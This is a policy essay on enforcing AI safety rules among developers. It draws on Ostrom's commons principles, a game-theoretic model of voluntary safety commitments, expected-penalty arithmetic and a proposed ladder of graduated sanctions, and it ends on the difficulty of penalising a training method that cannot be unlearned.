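The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that share pastures, fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. Many economists expected such resources to collapse unless a private owner or the state took control. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described communities that had managed them successfully for generations, and drew out eight principles that the lasting arrangements tended to follow. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, restates them for AI. In brief, they are:

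- clear boundaries around the resource and its users
- rules that suit local conditions and relate what people take to what they contribute
- a say in changing the rules for most of the people affected
- monitors who are users themselves or answer to the users
- graduated sanctions, which depend on the seriousness and context of the offence
- quick and cheap ways to settle disputes
- government recognition of the users' right to organise
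- several layers of organisation for larger systems.

In the Japanese villages that Ostrom described, guards patrolled the common land and could demand money or sake from anyone they caught breaking the rules. For serious or repeated offences, the village could cut off contact with a family and ultimately banish it. In the Swiss village of Törbel, an official who fined people for grazing too many cows could keep half the fine.

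Ostrom argued that most people will follow a rule if they believe others are following it too. A small penalty reminds the offender that people are watching and reassures everyone else that the rule still works. A heavy penalty for someone who made a mistake or had a bad year can cause enough resentment to weaken support for the whole arrangement.

Graduated penalties work among irrigators because they can watch each other with little effort while they wait for their turn, one theft of water rarely ruins the system, and neighbours expect to deal with each other for decades. A dozen AI developers also deal with each other repeatedly, and each company that speeds up leaves the others less time to prepare. But they cannot easily see each other's violations, and a single violation might do irreversible damage.

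Garrido-Merchán rated how well developed each of Ostrom's principles was in AI projects that share data, computing power or models. Graduated sanctions were among the least developed. Most projects can only exclude a member. For example, if several hospitals train a medical model together and one submits corrupted results, the others can expel it but have no milder penalty. He calls his ratings a qualitative map, not a measurement. The ratings also concern groups that choose to share, whereas frontier developers guard their methods.

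### A model of voluntary commitments

Requiring everyone to follow a safety rule has a downside if the rule turns out to be unnecessary. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses a mathematical model to test an alternative in which developers may decline to make a promise but are punished if they make one and break it.

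In the model, two developers race for a prize B, which takes about W rounds of work to reach. A safe developer pays a small extra cost and works at speed 1. An unsafe one works at speed s, which is greater than 1, but loses everything with probability p if it wins. Because the prize is much larger than any income along the way, a developer's average gain per round is roughly

- B/2W if both are safe
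- (1 − p)sB/2W if both are unsafe
- (1 − p)sB/W for an unsafe developer racing against a safe one, which gets almost nothing.

Both developers do better if both are safe when (1 − p)s is less than 1, that is, when p is greater than 1 − 1/s. But an unsafe developer can take the whole prize from a safe one, so unsafe behaviour spreads unless p is greater than 1 − 1/(3s). If s is 1.5, these thresholds for p are 33% and 78%. When p is between them, developers race unsafely although both would be better off if neither did. When p is below 33%, the faster, riskier approach is better for both in the model.

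Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 developers that tend to copy whichever strategies earn the most. A penalty slowed the offender and, if the other developer imposed it, slowed that developer somewhat too. When everyone could be punished for unsafe work, penalties that slowed the offender a lot and the punisher only a little suppressed even beneficial risk-taking, which in the model means risk-taking when p, the risk from unsafe work, is below 33%. When developers could choose whether to commit to working safely, most took risks at low values of p, and safe behaviour became more common in the range where they would otherwise have raced unsafely. Results were similar when an outside institution imposed the penalties.

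The system works because developers that have committed to safety work safely only with others that have done the same. If a rival refuses to commit, the committed developers race unsafely too, so the rival gains nothing by refusing. Punishment deals with developers that commit and then cheat. When penalties were weak compared with the cost of imposing them, some cheats survived.

The model assumes that developers can see when a partner has broken its promise, and that the losses from a disaster fall only on the developer that took the risk. These assumptions make it a poor guide to secret training methods. If an AI accident could harm millions of outsiders, what is best for two developers may be terrible for everyone else, and a right to refuse would be hard to justify. The compulsory membership that Thomas proposes suits that case better. Voluntary commitments could still help with promises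 that go beyond the law.

### When a penalty deters

A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if

q × F ≥ G

where q is the probability that it is caught and punished, F is the penalty, and G is what it gains by breaking the rule. Suppose that a forbidden method would earn a company $1 billion and that its annual turnover is $50 billion. A fine of 3%, the EU's maximum, would be $1.5 billion. The chance of detection must then be above 1/1.5, or 67%.

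A regulator that also takes back the gain can manage with less detection, because the company then risks F + G.

| Penalty for a violation worth $1 billion | Total the company stands to lose | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| California's maximum for one violation | $1 million | No rate is high enough |
| 3% of turnover | $1.5 billion | 67% |
| 3% of turnover and repayment of the gain | $2.5 billion | 40% |
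| $10 million a day for a year (the FRONTIER Act's maximum rate for one violation) | $3.65 billion | 27% |
| 10% of turnover and repayment of the gain | $6 billion | 17% |

In the earlier example of testing finished models, inspectors had a 16% chance of noticing a hidden twofold gain in efficiency. Even the heaviest penalty in the table would not quite deter that violation. If the method were worth $10 billion, a 3% fine would not deter the company even if inspectors always caught the violation.

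Raising the penalty seems an easy answer, but inspectors will sometimes accuse an honest company. If they wrongly punish an honest member with probability e, obeying the rule also has an expected cost of e × F. The condition becomes

(q − e) × F ≥ G

With a 5% error rate and a fine of $1.5 billion, the required detection rate rises from 67% to 72%. Each honest member would also lose an average of $75 million per annual review. If the body has twelve honest members, it has a 46% chance of wrongly punishing at least one of them in a given year. Companies that expected to be wrongly punished would fight to stay outside the system, or would tell inspectors as little as possible.

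A small first penalty greatly reduces this cost. If every finding carried a $1.5 billion fine, an honest company would expect to lose $150 million over two annual reviews. If the fine were $10 million for the first finding and $1.5 billion for the second, the expected loss would be less than $5 million. Repeated alarms are also stronger evidence of guilt. In the earlier example, in which five models in 100 had used a hidden fourfold improvement, only about half the alarms were genuine. If the same company triggered a second, independent alarm, the probability that it was guilty would be about 96%.

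However, the second alarm may not be independent of the first. A company with unusually good but lawful training data might look suspicious every time, so inspectors would need to investigate the first alarm properly rather than wait for a second. A small first fine also deters very little. If a company had a 70% chance of being caught and fined $10 million, its expected loss would be $7 million, against a gain of $1 billion. The first penalty for a proven violation can therefore be mild only if the company also loses what it gained from the violation.

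### A ladder of penalties

The laws and proposals above contain most of what a graduated system for AI research would need. One possible arrangement is this:

| Step | Trigger | Consequence | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An unexplained gain in efficiency, or an incomplete report | Confidential disclosure, with no fine for a truthful answer | Industry body |
| 2 | A proven failure to report | Public correction, a small fine and extra audits | Industry body |
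| 3 | Proven use of a forbidden method | An order to stop using it, repayment of the gain, and suspension of models trained with it | Industry body, with the agency's approval |
| 4 | Deliberate concealment or a repeated violation | A fine based on turnover and a lower limit on training runs | Government agency |
| 5 | Defiance of an order | Loss of access to computing power | Government agency, with prompt court review |

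A company would start at the step that matches the seriousness of its violation, so one that had hidden a forbidden training run would start at the fourth. At the first step, an honest company would lose only the time it takes to explain itself. Its explanation might reveal a valuable lawful method, which is another reason to keep competitors' staff away from the files.

To carry out the fifth step, the agency could order cloud companies to close the developer's accounts and order chip makers to stop deliveries, and inspectors could shut down monitored chips. This would hurt the developer more than almost any fine, but it would also hurt customers who rely on its models, which might make officials reluctant. Officials could begin with the chips used for training and experiments and let the developer keep serving its customers. Inspectors would then have to check that the developer did not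 use the remaining chips to run automated researchers.

### A method cannot be unlearned

Little is lost if a mild first penalty fails to stop a farmer from taking too much water, because the farmer can take less the next week. But a company that discovers a forbidden training method will still know it after paying a fine. If the method lets the company build an automated researcher that keeps it permanently ahead, there may be no second violation to punish more severely.

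The usual reply is that a regulator can punish the use of a method even if it can't remove the knowledge. It can forbid the company to run the method on monitored chips, sell a model trained with it, or use that model for further research. There is a precedent in American consumer law. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo-app company, delete face-recognition models it had developed with photographs from customers it had misled. Amodei's outline for legislation would also limit use. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors.

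Such orders work best if inspectors act quickly. Suppose a forbidden method would earn a company $50 million a month for 20 months, until a better method replaces it. If inspectors stop its use after five months, the company has gained $250 million, which they can recover in addition to imposing a fine. After 15 months, the company has gained $750 million and has probably used the resulting models to make further discoveries, which are much harder to take back.

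Penalties for using a method are most practical when the method helps only in large training runs. They are much weaker against the non-model gains that Goemans and colleagues describe, because a former employee could apply such a method to a public model on a few rented chips, and punishing the company would not prevent this.

Inspectors would also have to decide how far an order extends. If a company used a forbidden model to write training data for the next one, the second model would benefit from the violation even though its own training code broke no rule. Engineers could also use what they had learned from a forbidden method to develop a slightly different one. The order could cover every model that depended on the first, but inspectors would need reliable company records to trace them, and a company that had broken the rules might not have kept any.

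Restricting the use of a banned method, or of a model trained with it, cannot undo the publication of the method or the model's weights. Deliberate publication would therefore need a severe penalty for the first offence, while researchers who confidentially reported an accidental discovery to the authorities would need protection from punishment. A company that secretly trained a model capable of doing AI research without supervision would also have to face one of the heaviest penalties for a first offence. In these cases the regulator would have to give up the main advantage of small first penalties, and a mistaken accusation could do enormous harm to an honest company.
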